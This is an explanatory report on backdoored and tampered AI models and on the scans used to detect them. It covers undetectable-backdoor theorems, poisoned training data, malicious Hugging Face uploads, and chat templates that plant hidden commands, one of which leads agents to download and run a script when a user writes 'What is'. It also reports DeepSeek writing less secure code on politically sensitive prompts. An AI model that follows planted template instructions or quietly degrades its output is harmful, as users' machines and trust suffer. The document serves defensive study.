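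Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient program can tell the doctored numbers from untampered ones if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar problems. The researchers also describe a comparable backdoor for another simple type of network, under a different assumption.

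They conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorems support this only in the sense that no detector can catch every backdoor, so some backdoors may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. The stronger theorem also applies to networks with one random layer that training never changes, whereas developers adjust all the layers of a large language model. It is not known whether a backdoor that strong could survive such training.

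### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) responds to the 2022 result, which two of the same researchers had worked on. It proposes removing backdoors without first detecting them, much as washing one's hands removes unseen germs. The idea comes from a method for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers, with results wrapping round at some large n, but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs. A user who needs x + y may hit one of those inputs. They can instead pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer is x + y if all three calculations are right. Each calculation uses random-looking inputs, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most 45 per cent. Repeating this with new values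 of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same trick can defeat a backdoor, because an attacker who has corrupted the answer to one chosen input can't also have corrupted the answers to most of the random inputs that replace it. The researchers prove that it works for some learning problems, including those where the right answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function. A defender can use it without trusting the model or seeing its weights, but must know that the right answers have this structure. Nobody has shown that the right replies to requests for computer code have a similar structure, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

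The 2022 paper had suggested a simpler defence, adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change, or corrupt the answers to all nearby inputs.

### Scanning two million models

Even a good scanner would have trouble with a large repository if backdoors were rare. In a hypothetical example where all the numbers are assumed, a site holds 2 million models, 20 of which have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones.

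| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean | About 20,000 | About 1,980,000 | 1,999,980 |

The site's staff would have about 20,000 alarms to investigate, and 18 of them would be real. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of models with a backdoor, the share of alarms that are real is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

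With these numbers, only about 0.09 per cent of alarms would be real, or one in 1,100. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would find only two more backdoored models. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 clean models, and a tester would need to check more than 300,000 clean models to show a rate that low.

A second scan of the flagged models would help if its errors were independent of the first scan's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 216 alarms, of which about 16 would be real backdoors. Two scanners that look for similar traces would probably share some errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. Microsoft's scanner supplies a candidate trigger with each alarm, which staff can test.

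An alarm is much more likely to be correct when there is already a reason to suspect the model. If investigators thought a particular model had a one in ten chance of containing a backdoor, an alarm from the same scanner would raise that to about 91 per cent. Scanning a whole repository is also a poor way to estimate how common backdoors are unless someone checks the alarms, since almost all of 20,000 flagged models could be clean.

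### What a signature proves about a model

Developers can use digital signatures to protect the models they publish. The developer calculates a hash of the model file and signs it with a secret key. A user with the developer's public key can then confirm that someone with the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. The check doesn't show whether the model already had a backdoor when the developer signed it.

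Signing therefore protects against only some of the attackers described earlier:

| Attacker | Does checking the original developer's signature help? |
|---|---|
| Contributor of data | No, because the developer signs the model after training it on the poisoned data |
| Trainer | No, because the trainer can plant the backdoor before anyone signs |
| Insider | Only if the insider changes the file after signing and can't sign it again |
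| Re-publisher | Yes, if the user accepts only the original developer's signature |
| Intruder at the repository | Yes, unless the intruder also has the signing key |

The user also has to check whose signature it is. The company behind PoisonGPT could have signed its model under the misspelt publisher name, and the signature would have been valid for that name. A signature, like a published hash, doesn't carry over to a compressed or fine-tuned copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but users then have to trust that person as well as the original developer.

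A provenance record gives a model's history, such as who trained it, on what data and from which earlier model. If the developer signs the record, users can check who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since. They still can't tell whether it is true or whether the listed data contained poisoned examples. If someone later finds a backdoor, investigators can use the record to trace which other models came from the same data or weights.

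Cryptography can, in principle, go further and prove that a supplier ran a particular training program on particular data. The 2022 paper explains that even this may not be enough, because its stronger backdoor changes only the random numbers that training starts from. The customer would also have to supply those numbers, demand proof that the supplier drew them honestly, or get them from several servers that aren't all dishonest. Producing a proof of training takes considerably more computation than the training itself. These proofs also work best for customers who already know which program to run, and many customers hire a supplier because they don't know.

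## Which cases of tampering have been found outside the laboratory?

Investigators have found model files and chat templates altered in ways that could harm anyone who downloaded them. These cases show that people outside research have attempted such attacks. They provide much less evidence that the attacks succeeded, because investigators usually have the file and a download count but can't see what happened on the computers that loaded it.

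### How to tell a demonstration from an attack

A security researcher and a thief can upload very similar files to the same site. The researcher may publish a file that gets past the site's scanner because it is convincing evidence that the scanner misses a certain kind of payload. Anyone counting attacks therefore has to decide which uploads to exclude.

An upload is reasonably called an attack if its payload would harm people who hadn't agreed to a test and its publisher was trying to reach such people. A payload that copies saved passwords is harmful, whereas one that opens the calculator on a stranger's computer only shows that its author could have run something worse. Many payloads fall between these two, so it also matters whether the publisher explained what the file was and whether they tried to get strangers to load it, for example by imitating a well-known developer.

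Some suspected cases are easy to rule out. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt reported a file on Hugging Face as suspicious. Someone replied that the 44-byte file demonstrated a missing check in a program that reads GGUF files. The repository was labeled "security poc" (proof of concept) and fully described the flaw, with a proposed fix. Lionhearrtt accepted the mistake, but a count of user reports would still have included the file as a suspected malicious model.

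PoisonGPT is harder to classify. Mithril Security published it under a misspelt publisher name and later explained that it was a demonstration. An outsider who found it before that announcement might reasonably have called it an attack. But if such demonstrations counted as attacks, the total would rise whenever a laboratory repeated the experiment, even if no criminal had ever tried it.

The test can fail because an attacker can label a malicious file as research, or because a careless researcher can publish one that works on anyone who loads it. Both possibilities complicate the first large set of cases.

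### The models JFrog reported in 2024

The security company JFrog scans new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day. In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with what it called real, harmful payloads, after excluding false positives. But later in the post, JFrog wrote that most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes. One example opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's own team had uploaded another to show that Hugging Face's scanner would miss it.

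JFrog gave a much smaller number in an email to an Ars Technica reporter, whose article l33tdawg (2024) reposted. It said that ten of the models were "truly malicious", meaning that they actually compromised a user's security when loaded. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about 20 per cent of the flagged models opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets somebody elsewhere type commands on the user's computer. If both figures describe the same 100 models, about 20 opened a reverse shell and JFrog regarded at most half of those as truly malicious, so it evidently didn't treat a dangerous payload as proof of an attack.

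In JFrog's main example, a new user called baller423 uploaded a PyTorch model that opened a reverse shell to an internet address in South Korea. The address belonged to KREONET, a network for universities and research institutes. After the model disappeared from the site, JFrog found the same payload, with a different address, in a model from another account, star23. That model's description included a warning not to download it. JFrog concluded that the publishers might be researchers, but objected that researchers shouldn't release working malicious code that connects to a real server.

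The evidence of victims is weak. JFrog inferred that people who complained about another star23 model were victims, but they could have recognised the file as malicious from a scanner's warning or by inspecting it, without loading it. JFrog then set up a honeypot, a decoy computer with fake passwords on it, and let it connect to the server named in the payload. Nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day. The test produced no evidence of theft, but it doesn't prove that the model was harmless, because the operator may have recognised the decoy or lost interest.

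The "backdoor" in JFrog's title is this remote access to a computer. JFrog didn't report that anyone had changed what the models had learned.

### Two broken files in February 2025

A year later, ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more models on Hugging Face with reverse shells that the site's scanner had not flagged. Both were broken pickle files, with malicious code near the beginning and an error after it that stopped the loading process. Their publishers had also compressed them in a format that PyTorch's standard loading function can't open, so a user who followed the normal procedure would probably have seen an error message and avoided infection.

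ReversingLabs thought the files looked "more like a proof-of-concept", and its co-founder Tomislav Pericin contrasted them with "active threats" in a press release. The files didn't imitate a popular model, and an attacker who wanted many victims would have had little reason to publish a model that most people couldn't load. ReversingLabs reported the files on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. ReversingLabs named no victims.

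Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) estimated from screenshots of the deleted pages that the models had been online for more than eight months. It also noted that the name of one, ballr7, resembled the names in JFrog's report. The same person may have made both sets of models, although anybody who had read the report could have copied the name.

Later accounts described intent less carefully. heise online's *Hugging Face* repeated the proof-of-concept remark but also said that malicious actors had infiltrated the site. *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of software compromises, describes an attack that exploited users' trust in Hugging Face. An analyst counting entries in such a catalogue would therefore count two probable tests as one attack.

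Other pickle files show clearer signs of malicious intent. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch models on Hugging Face that, when loaded, downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider continuing control of a computer. In one case, the trojan connected to its operator's server through a service that hid the server's location. Someone who only wanted to demonstrate that a pickle file can run code would not have needed a trojan or a hidden server.

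### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face, in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but the new instructions told users to run a script that came with the repository.

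The script first printed fake training results so that it looked like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public website, which let the attacker change the payload without touching the repository. On Windows, that command led through several more steps to an infostealer, a program that steals private data. It took saved browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data and screenshots. On Linux and Mac computers, the command failed without showing an error.

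This case easily meets the test for an attack because the publisher imitated a real developer, hid what the script did, and used a payload whose only plausible purpose was theft. HiddenLayer also found six repositories, all uploaded on 24 April under another account, anthfu, with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Most of the repositories had names suggesting versions of popular models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

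The attacker's identity is less clear. One of the attacker's domains had also distributed a program that contacted a server from an earlier malware campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the earlier campaign used ValleyRAT, a trojan that analysts attribute exclusively to the Chinese group Silver Fox. HiddenLayer said only that the two campaigns might be linked. Criminals can share or rent servers, so the connection doesn't establish who was behind the fake model.

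The repository came from an unknown publisher, but it recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours and reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. HiddenLayer said the numbers were "almost certainly" inflated to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had usernames that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits.

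Even a genuine download infected a computer only if the user ran the script on Windows and security software didn't stop it. HiddenLayer watched the malware send stolen data from an isolated test machine, which proves that it worked, but didn't say how many computers were infected. Fadilpašić nevertheless wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the criminals had distributed the malware to "more than 240,000 computers". The real number of victims is unknown and was probably far lower, though it would be surprising if there were none, since the repository spent hours at the top of a busy site.

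### Altered chat templates in November 2026

The fake Privacy Filter relied on a script that users had to start. Six months later, two accounts on Hugging Face used chat templates to present malicious commands to users and their software. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) describes finding the accounts by scanning the site's public model repositories for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious repositories, which people had downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November.

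The accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, worked in different ways. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives the downloads for each:

| Repositories | Downloads by 27 November | What the publisher altered | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k's version of Qwen3.5-9B | 1,488 | Added a trojan to the model file, then changed the template | Somebody, or an agent, had to run a command that the model displayed |
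| Mir2k's Inkling-2-Mini | 458 | The same, with the trojan compressed | The same |
| Three timdedid models | 482 | Changed the template only | An agent with access to the computer's command line had to follow a hidden instruction |

Mir2k put an 11-megabyte Windows trojan called ollie after the weights in the model files. Programs that run GGUF models stop reading where the weights end, so the models still worked and the trojan stayed inactive. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the templates to add a hidden instruction telling the model to begin every reply with a line for PowerShell, the command tool built into Windows. Running that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, a Russian account of the findings, ollie could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency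 on an idle computer.

Press accounts disagree about whether the trojan started by itself. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Japanese news report, says that the malware would run once an application had loaded the changed template. The Russian article says that chatting with the model did not infect the computer and that the user had to run the command. So does 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article from Hong Kong that describes the command as disguised as a technical fix. Their version fits the primary report, in which Düzgün writes that the template made the model print the command. Printed text does nothing until a person or another program runs it. This offers less protection to people who let an agent run commands without asking them first.

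The timdedid models targeted such agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added an instruction to download a script and run it. Düzgün could not establish what the script did, so the evidence of intent is slightly weaker than for Mir2k, where he had the complete trojan. Still, a template that makes someone else's agent secretly run an unknown program has no obvious innocent use.

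Under the definition given at the start, the timdedid models had a model backdoor and the Mir2k models did not. Mir2k's changed template affected every reply, so there was no trigger. The timdedid template acted only on a chosen phrase, "What is", though this is so common that a user might have triggered it on the first day. The backdoor was in the settings rather than the weights. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had already warned of this method, and Hugging Face had known about it for about 17 months when Düzgün found the five repositories.

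### How many people did the templates reach?

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that figure is based on downloads. One person or automated program can download a model several times. Some users had Macs or Linux computers, where a Windows trojan wouldn't run, and others presumably ignored a strange command at the top of a reply.

The timing of the downloads reduces the number further. ThreatRoundup notes that copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November contain the trojan but not the changed template. The two models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November, only about a day after the change, so most of those copies probably lacked the changed template. Users would have had to download the file again to get it.

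黃 reports 2,807 downloads across all five repositories by 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had taken them down. That is 379 more than two days earlier, and some of the additional downloads may have come from researchers who had read the report.

The accounts also conflict on when the Mir2k models appeared. HeadTopics gives 14 and 16 November, while *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives 22 and 24 November. 黃 writes that the early files were completely clean, but ThreatRoundup and HeadTopics both say that the trojan was in them before the template changed. It would be safer for early users to assume that they have the trojan, even if it never ran.

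Nearly all of these articles depend on Düzgün's analysis, so their number adds little to its reliability. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) made its own check, confirming on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. It also found that one of the timdedid models was still available from Ollama, a program and download service for running models at home. The model's Ollama page showed 173 downloads, and the file's published hash matched that of the malicious file.

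### Attacks around a model

Some attackers target servers that run models instead of publishing a model themselves. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes an attack on a decoy server that imitated a computer running Ollama. The attacker sent requests that tried to make the server download and run an installer. In one request, the attacker tried to create a new model whose template contained code for the computer to execute. The malware would have mined cryptocurrency for the attacker and accepted further commands. The attacker didn't know that Akamai was watching, so this was a real attempt to misuse a template. But because the target was a decoy, the case can't show whether the method had worked on any other server.

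Other campaigns use a model repository only as a place to advertise. In late November 2026, JFrog found at least 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face that promised cheats for the game Roblox. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, visitors who followed the links eventually reached a page with instructions to run a command that installed an infostealer. The attackers had also created at least 201 model repositories, some with fake pages and others empty. Nobody reported an altered model in any of them. A count of "malicious repositories on Hugging Face" could include these pages and so rise by thousands in a few days without any tampering.

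### Interference with training

Attackers who interfere with training leave less behind for outsiders to inspect. The clearest example of an insider doing this comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, it said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said the incident had not affected its commercial products, and that online reports of the damage, which mentioned 8,000 graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars, were seriously exaggerated.

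If the company's account is right, an insider's tampering disrupted the work. The account describes sabotage and doesn't mention a trigger, so it isn't evidence of a backdoor. The company also has reason to play down the damage. The case matters mainly because it shows that someone with ordinary access can interfere with training at a large developer.

Some artists poison data openly to protect their work. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes small changes to an image so that a model trained on it learns a false association, such as linking the word "dog" to pictures of cats. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt an image generator's response to one prompt. They reported 250,000 downloads in the first five days.

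People who publish images treated with Nightshade are trying to change any model trained on them without permission. Nightshade's download count doesn't show how many treated images are online, how many a developer collected, or whether they survived the developer's filtering. To demonstrate an effect, someone would have to find a released model with the false association and trace that association to the treated images. Nightshade is meant to make a model worse at certain subjects for everyone, which is data poisoning without a backdoor.

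The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims, may be an attempt to influence language models on a much larger scale. The sites produce millions of articles a year but attract few human readers, so some researchers suspected that the articles were meant to be collected as text for AI companies. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time when asked about them. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* used a different set of questions and found a rate of about 5 per cent.

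Neither figure shows that the network changed a model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a claim from a Pravda page that was never in their training data. The later study suggests that the chatbots mostly cited these sites on obscure subjects for which better sources were scarce. A stronger test would turn off web search and compare models trained before and after the articles appeared. Even then, the same claims might have reached the training data from other Russian sources.

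### DeepSeek's code and the problem of intent

A model can also behave as though it had a backdoor when nobody planted one. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Its programs had serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time without such a mention, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

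The result resembles a backdoor because words unrelated to the programming task changed the quality of the code. It would work poorly as an attack, though, because the phrase added a flaw to about one program in twelve, while almost a fifth had flaws without it. In Mada's experiment with Linux kernel code, the planted line appeared in every triggered edit and in none of the others.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested instead that training the model to follow official political positions had the side effect of teaching it to associate certain subjects with bad behaviour in general. To establish that there was a deliberate backdoor, investigators would need evidence such as poisoned training examples, internal messages or an account from somebody involved.

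### What the known cases leave open about weight backdoors

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of someone planting a backdoor in a model's weights to harm users. The malicious files carried ordinary malware, and the timdedid backdoor was in a template. The evidence about training shows sabotage or attempted influence, but no trigger has been established.

This pattern partly reflects what investigators look for. JFrog and ReversingLabs found their cases by searching files for suspicious code. Düzgün's tool, GGUF Radar, examines a model's template and any extra data in its file without running the model. It can also produce a cleaned copy, but the copy keeps the original weights, including any backdoor in them.

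## What do scans of public model repositories find?

A scan of a large, known set of models can estimate what share of the models on a site are harmful. The known cases can't provide that estimate because they were discovered one at a time. Scans that counted malicious models have found between zero and 47 per 100,000. The results vary largely because the scans searched different files for different things.

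### Malicious code in model files

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes an early scan from 2024, in which Zhao and colleagues used MalHug, a tool they had built, to check more than 705,000 models on Hugging Face. MalHug extracted suspicious code from model files and dataset loading scripts, traced how data moved through it, and looked for patterns typical of malware. It identified 91 malicious models, or about 13 per 100,000.

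Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, loads each model on a Linux computer, gives it a made-up input and records what the computer does. It then compares the record with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a private key and sending data to an outside server. A model counts as malicious only if it does something harmful during this test.

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope (a Chinese repository) and 10,000 on Kaggle (a site for data scientists). ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, a rate of 39 per 100,000 models there. They kept it running on Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more among 224,164 models, or 47 per 100,000. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

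Ali and Case describe two of the first 41 as real-world malware. One was in a repository presented as a version of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. The weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10 kilobytes and contained a command to open a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield found it, and Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days.

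The other file imitated a LoRA adapter. When ModelShield loaded it, the file collected the computer's name, its list of user accounts and its environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords or access keys. It then sent the data to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanners had flagged the file, and nobody had downloaded it, but it was still online in September.

Even these two may have been experiments rather than criminal attacks. Both files carried harmful payloads and posed as ordinary models, but one came from an account called LQCTestingSpace and the other from a repository called test-lora-weights.

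Most of the other files look like research. Of the 41 repository names, 33 contain "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on a computer). Someone who chooses a name like "pickle-scanner-bypass" is probably not trying to trick strangers into loading the file. One account had uploaded nine of the 41, and three accounts together had uploaded 19. JFrog's finds in 2024 were also mostly the work of researchers and bug hunters.

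Excluding those 33 leaves eight models, or 7.6 per 100,000. Counting only the two that Ali and Case call real malware gives 1.9 per 100,000. Two more cases in the later run bring the total to four among about 329,000 models, or 1.2 per 100,000.

The research uploads may also explain why ModelShield found no malicious models on ModelScope or Kaggle, since researchers who want to test Hugging Face's scanners have to upload their files to Hugging Face. If malicious models were as common on the other two sites as on Hugging Face, 40,000 models would have included about 16, so finding none is unlikely to be luck. But at the rate for real malware, a scan of that many models would be expected to find fewer than one, so the result is weak evidence on whether criminals avoid ModelScope and Kaggle.

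### Hidden instructions in chat templates

A template is much smaller than the model it comes with, so checking one takes less work. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes how the software company Splunk examined templates from the 156,838 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. Its scanner downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, enough to read the template. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 records, and further comparison narrowed these to about 50 templates to inspect.

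Hodgkinson looked for templates that differed significantly from the one displayed in the repository, especially ones that added instructions a user wouldn't see. Most of the differences were matters of style or changes to suit other software. None appeared malicious, and Hodgkinson concluded that template poisoning was "a plausible but currently unexploited risk".

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the number of models suggests. Splunk collected data from roughly 156,000 files, about one per model. But publishers often offer the same model in several sizes, and the April 2026 count by Fogel and colleagues gives an average of about ten GGUF files per repository. An attacker could alter the template in just one of those files, and Splunk could have missed it.

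On 26 November 2026, Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for harmful templates and for programs hidden in GGUF files. It found the five repositories published by Mir2k and timdedid, or 0.15 per 100,000. According to Faisal, only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. Dividing by that number gives 2.2 per 100,000.

Both denominators are defensible. Düzgün points out that models in other formats also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, which an attacker could alter too. But the trojans in the Mir2k models came after the end of the weights, and the safetensors loader rejects files with extra data there, so the smaller denominator is better for estimating how often GGUF files contain this kind of malware.

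Malspark's findings are consistent with Splunk's result, because the attackers uploaded their models months after Splunk's scan. Splunk's method might have detected the altered templates, but it would have missed the trojans because it read only the beginning of each file.

### Why the rates differ

| Scan | Models or repositories examined | What counted as malicious | Found | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
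| MalHug, 2024 | Over 705,000 on Hugging Face | Code that resembled malware | 91 | About 13 |
| ModelShield, first run | 105,000 on Hugging Face, uploaded 25 March to 5 May 2026 | Harmful action when run | 41 | 39 |
| ModelShield, first run | 40,000 on ModelScope and Kaggle, same period | Harmful action when run | 0 | 0 |
| ModelShield, later run | 224,164 on Hugging Face, up to 19 August 2026 | Harmful action when run | 105 | 47 |
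| Splunk, January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face | Template with malicious hidden instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Malspark, 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories on Hugging Face | Harmful template or hidden program in a GGUF file | 5 | 0.15 |
| Malspark, GGUF only | 226,310 of those repositories | The same | 5 | 2.2 |

The first of ModelShield's rates for Hugging Face is more than 250 times Malspark's overall rate. Much of the gap comes from the file types they checked. ModelShield's finds were mostly in pickle and related formats, and it doesn't support GGUF, the format of every malicious model Malspark found.

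Of ModelShield's 41 finds, 29 were still online in September. Unless Hugging Face removed all 29 in the next two months, some were among the 3.27 million repositories that Malspark scanned, yet none was among its five finds. Malspark's figure of 0.15 per 100,000 therefore can't be the rate for all kinds of malicious models on Hugging Face.

Scan results also depend on timing. ModelShield checked recent uploads and found its 41 malicious models between six hours and 23 days after their repositories first appeared. Malspark counted the models still online on one day, so its total included years of older, mostly harmless models but left out any malicious ones that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake Privacy Filter. The same scan three days later would have found none of the five repositories, because Hugging Face had disabled them by then.

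TechRadar reports that the people behind the fake game-cheat pages worked in waves, and that JFrog's researchers think they expected each batch to last no more than a couple of days. A monthly scan could miss several waves.

The count also depends on the definition of "malicious". Adding that campaign's 201 model repositories to Malspark's five would make the count about 40 times as large, although none is known to contain an altered model.

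These differences also mean that the table can't show a trend. The rate of 39 per 100,000 in 2026 is three times MalHug's rate in 2024, but the number of attacks may not have tripled. Nine uploads from one account raised ModelShield's rate from 30 to 39. Researchers may also have become more active, and ModelShield may detect payloads that MalHug would have missed.

### How often are scanners wrong?

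Scanners that read a file without running it often look for functions that can do harm, but many harmless models use some of the same functions. Ali and Case ran four such scanners on 10,000 of their models and got 565 alarms. They checked these by hand and found that only eight of the models were malicious. The other 557 alarms, almost 99 per cent, were false. If the 10,000 were typical, the four scanners would have raised nearly 6,000 false alarms across all 105,000 models from Hugging Face.

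Checking a model by running it can also produce false alarms. Ali and Case cite an earlier method, by Casey and colleagues, that watched for suspicious activity while a model loaded. In that study, 84 per cent of the flagged models were false positives. The method recorded events such as network connections, but not enough context to tell whether they were harmful. An ordinary model may also connect to the internet, for example to download its weights.

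ModelShield avoids many false alarms by separating the model's own activity from that of the surrounding software and looking for whole sequences of actions. But it found only five of the eight malicious models in the sample of 10,000. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before their payloads could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more. Eight in 10,000 is 80 per 100,000, twice the rate ModelShield found in the full set, though eight cases are too few for a precise estimate.

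Ali and Case also tested the scanners on the 84 malicious and 252 harmless models that Kellas and colleagues had collected for PickleBall. The last column of this table shows how the same scanners did on ModelShield's 41 finds.

| Scanner | Malicious models found, out of 84 | Harmless models flagged, out of 252 | Found among ModelShield's 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
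| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little because those 41 models are the ones it found. ModelScan missed 29 of them, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses as part of its own checks, missed 18. When Ali and Case found the models, Hugging Face's scanners had fully flagged six and partly flagged one. Malicious uploads can therefore stay online without a warning, although many of these files were experiments designed to get past a scanner, so they may have been harder to detect than an average attack.

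In the other test, ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious models. Of those 37, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, including 16 that only printed text. These 23 aren't malicious under ModelShield's definition, so whether they count as errors depends on what a scan is meant to measure. The definition also treats similar behavior differently. One of the 41 models on Hugging Face was counted as malicious because it ran a command that usually just creates an empty file, but several test models that created harmless files in other ways were not.

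Four of the misses had payloads written for Windows, which couldn't work on ModelShield's Linux computers. This is a more serious gap, because the clearest criminal cases of 2026 targeted Windows users. The account anthfu uploaded its six malicious repositories on 24 April, during ModelShield's first run, but Ali and Case's list of finds doesn't name it. ModelShield may not have scanned those repositories. Even if it did, it could have missed them, because their payload failed on Linux and their instructions relied on users to start a separate script. A scan's results could therefore include dozens of experiments but miss a real campaign.

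Attackers can also design a malicious file to evade scanners, so finding nothing doesn't prove that a repository is safe.

### What do Protect AI's 352,000 issues measure?

Much larger numbers come from Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" across 51,700 of them. This is a count of warnings, averaging almost seven per affected model. The total can grow simply because Protect AI scans more files or adds new checks, so it does not by itself support the article's claim that the problem of malicious models "has scaled".

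The number of models examined is also uncertain. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that by April 2025 Protect AI's database contained 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories. The Next Web is probably describing the same work and counting each scan as a separate model. The share of models with a warning would be 1.3 per cent out of 4 million scans, or 3.7 per cent out of 1.4 million repositories.

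Even 1.3 per cent is 1,300 per 100,000, more than 30 times ModelShield's first rate. The difference is partly because a warning can concern an unsafe feature rather than an attack. Nguyen and colleagues describe a sentiment analysis model that carries a warning because its pickle file could run code. The model has more than 655,000 downloads, and they found references to it in 449 code repositories, but they don't report that anyone had put malware in it.

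Some of the warnings may also be false alarms. In Ali and Case's test, ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless models. That is higher than the share of Hugging Face repositories with any warning. The comparison is rough because the test used models in pickle-based formats, while many Hugging Face repositories use safer ones, and because Protect AI may use other checks besides ModelScan.

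Nguyen and colleagues found 16,977 flagged models in Protect AI's database in January 2026, about a third of the earlier 51,700. The smaller number may leave out models that were merely suspicious, and removals from Hugging Face might also have reduced it. Neither number can be used as a count of attacks unless someone checks the individual models.

### Downloads, victims and weight backdoors

An upload does no harm until someone loads it, and 35 of the 41 uploads ModelShield found had no downloads when Ali and Case detected them. The other six had 424 downloads in total. In the later run, ModelShield found a malicious imitation of MiniLM, a small language model, within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. An unknown model rarely attracts so many people so quickly, so many of those downloads may have come from software that collects or checks new uploads.

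To find evidence of use beyond download counts, Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of the 16,977 flagged models and found 3,757 of them (22 per cent) in at least one project. They also found 419 fine-tuned versions of flagged models and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face that referred to them. Many developers evidently use models despite a public warning. The search measures how many projects could be affected if a flagged model were malicious. But many of the models may never have contained malware, and the search doesn't show how often the code ran or how many attacks succeeded.

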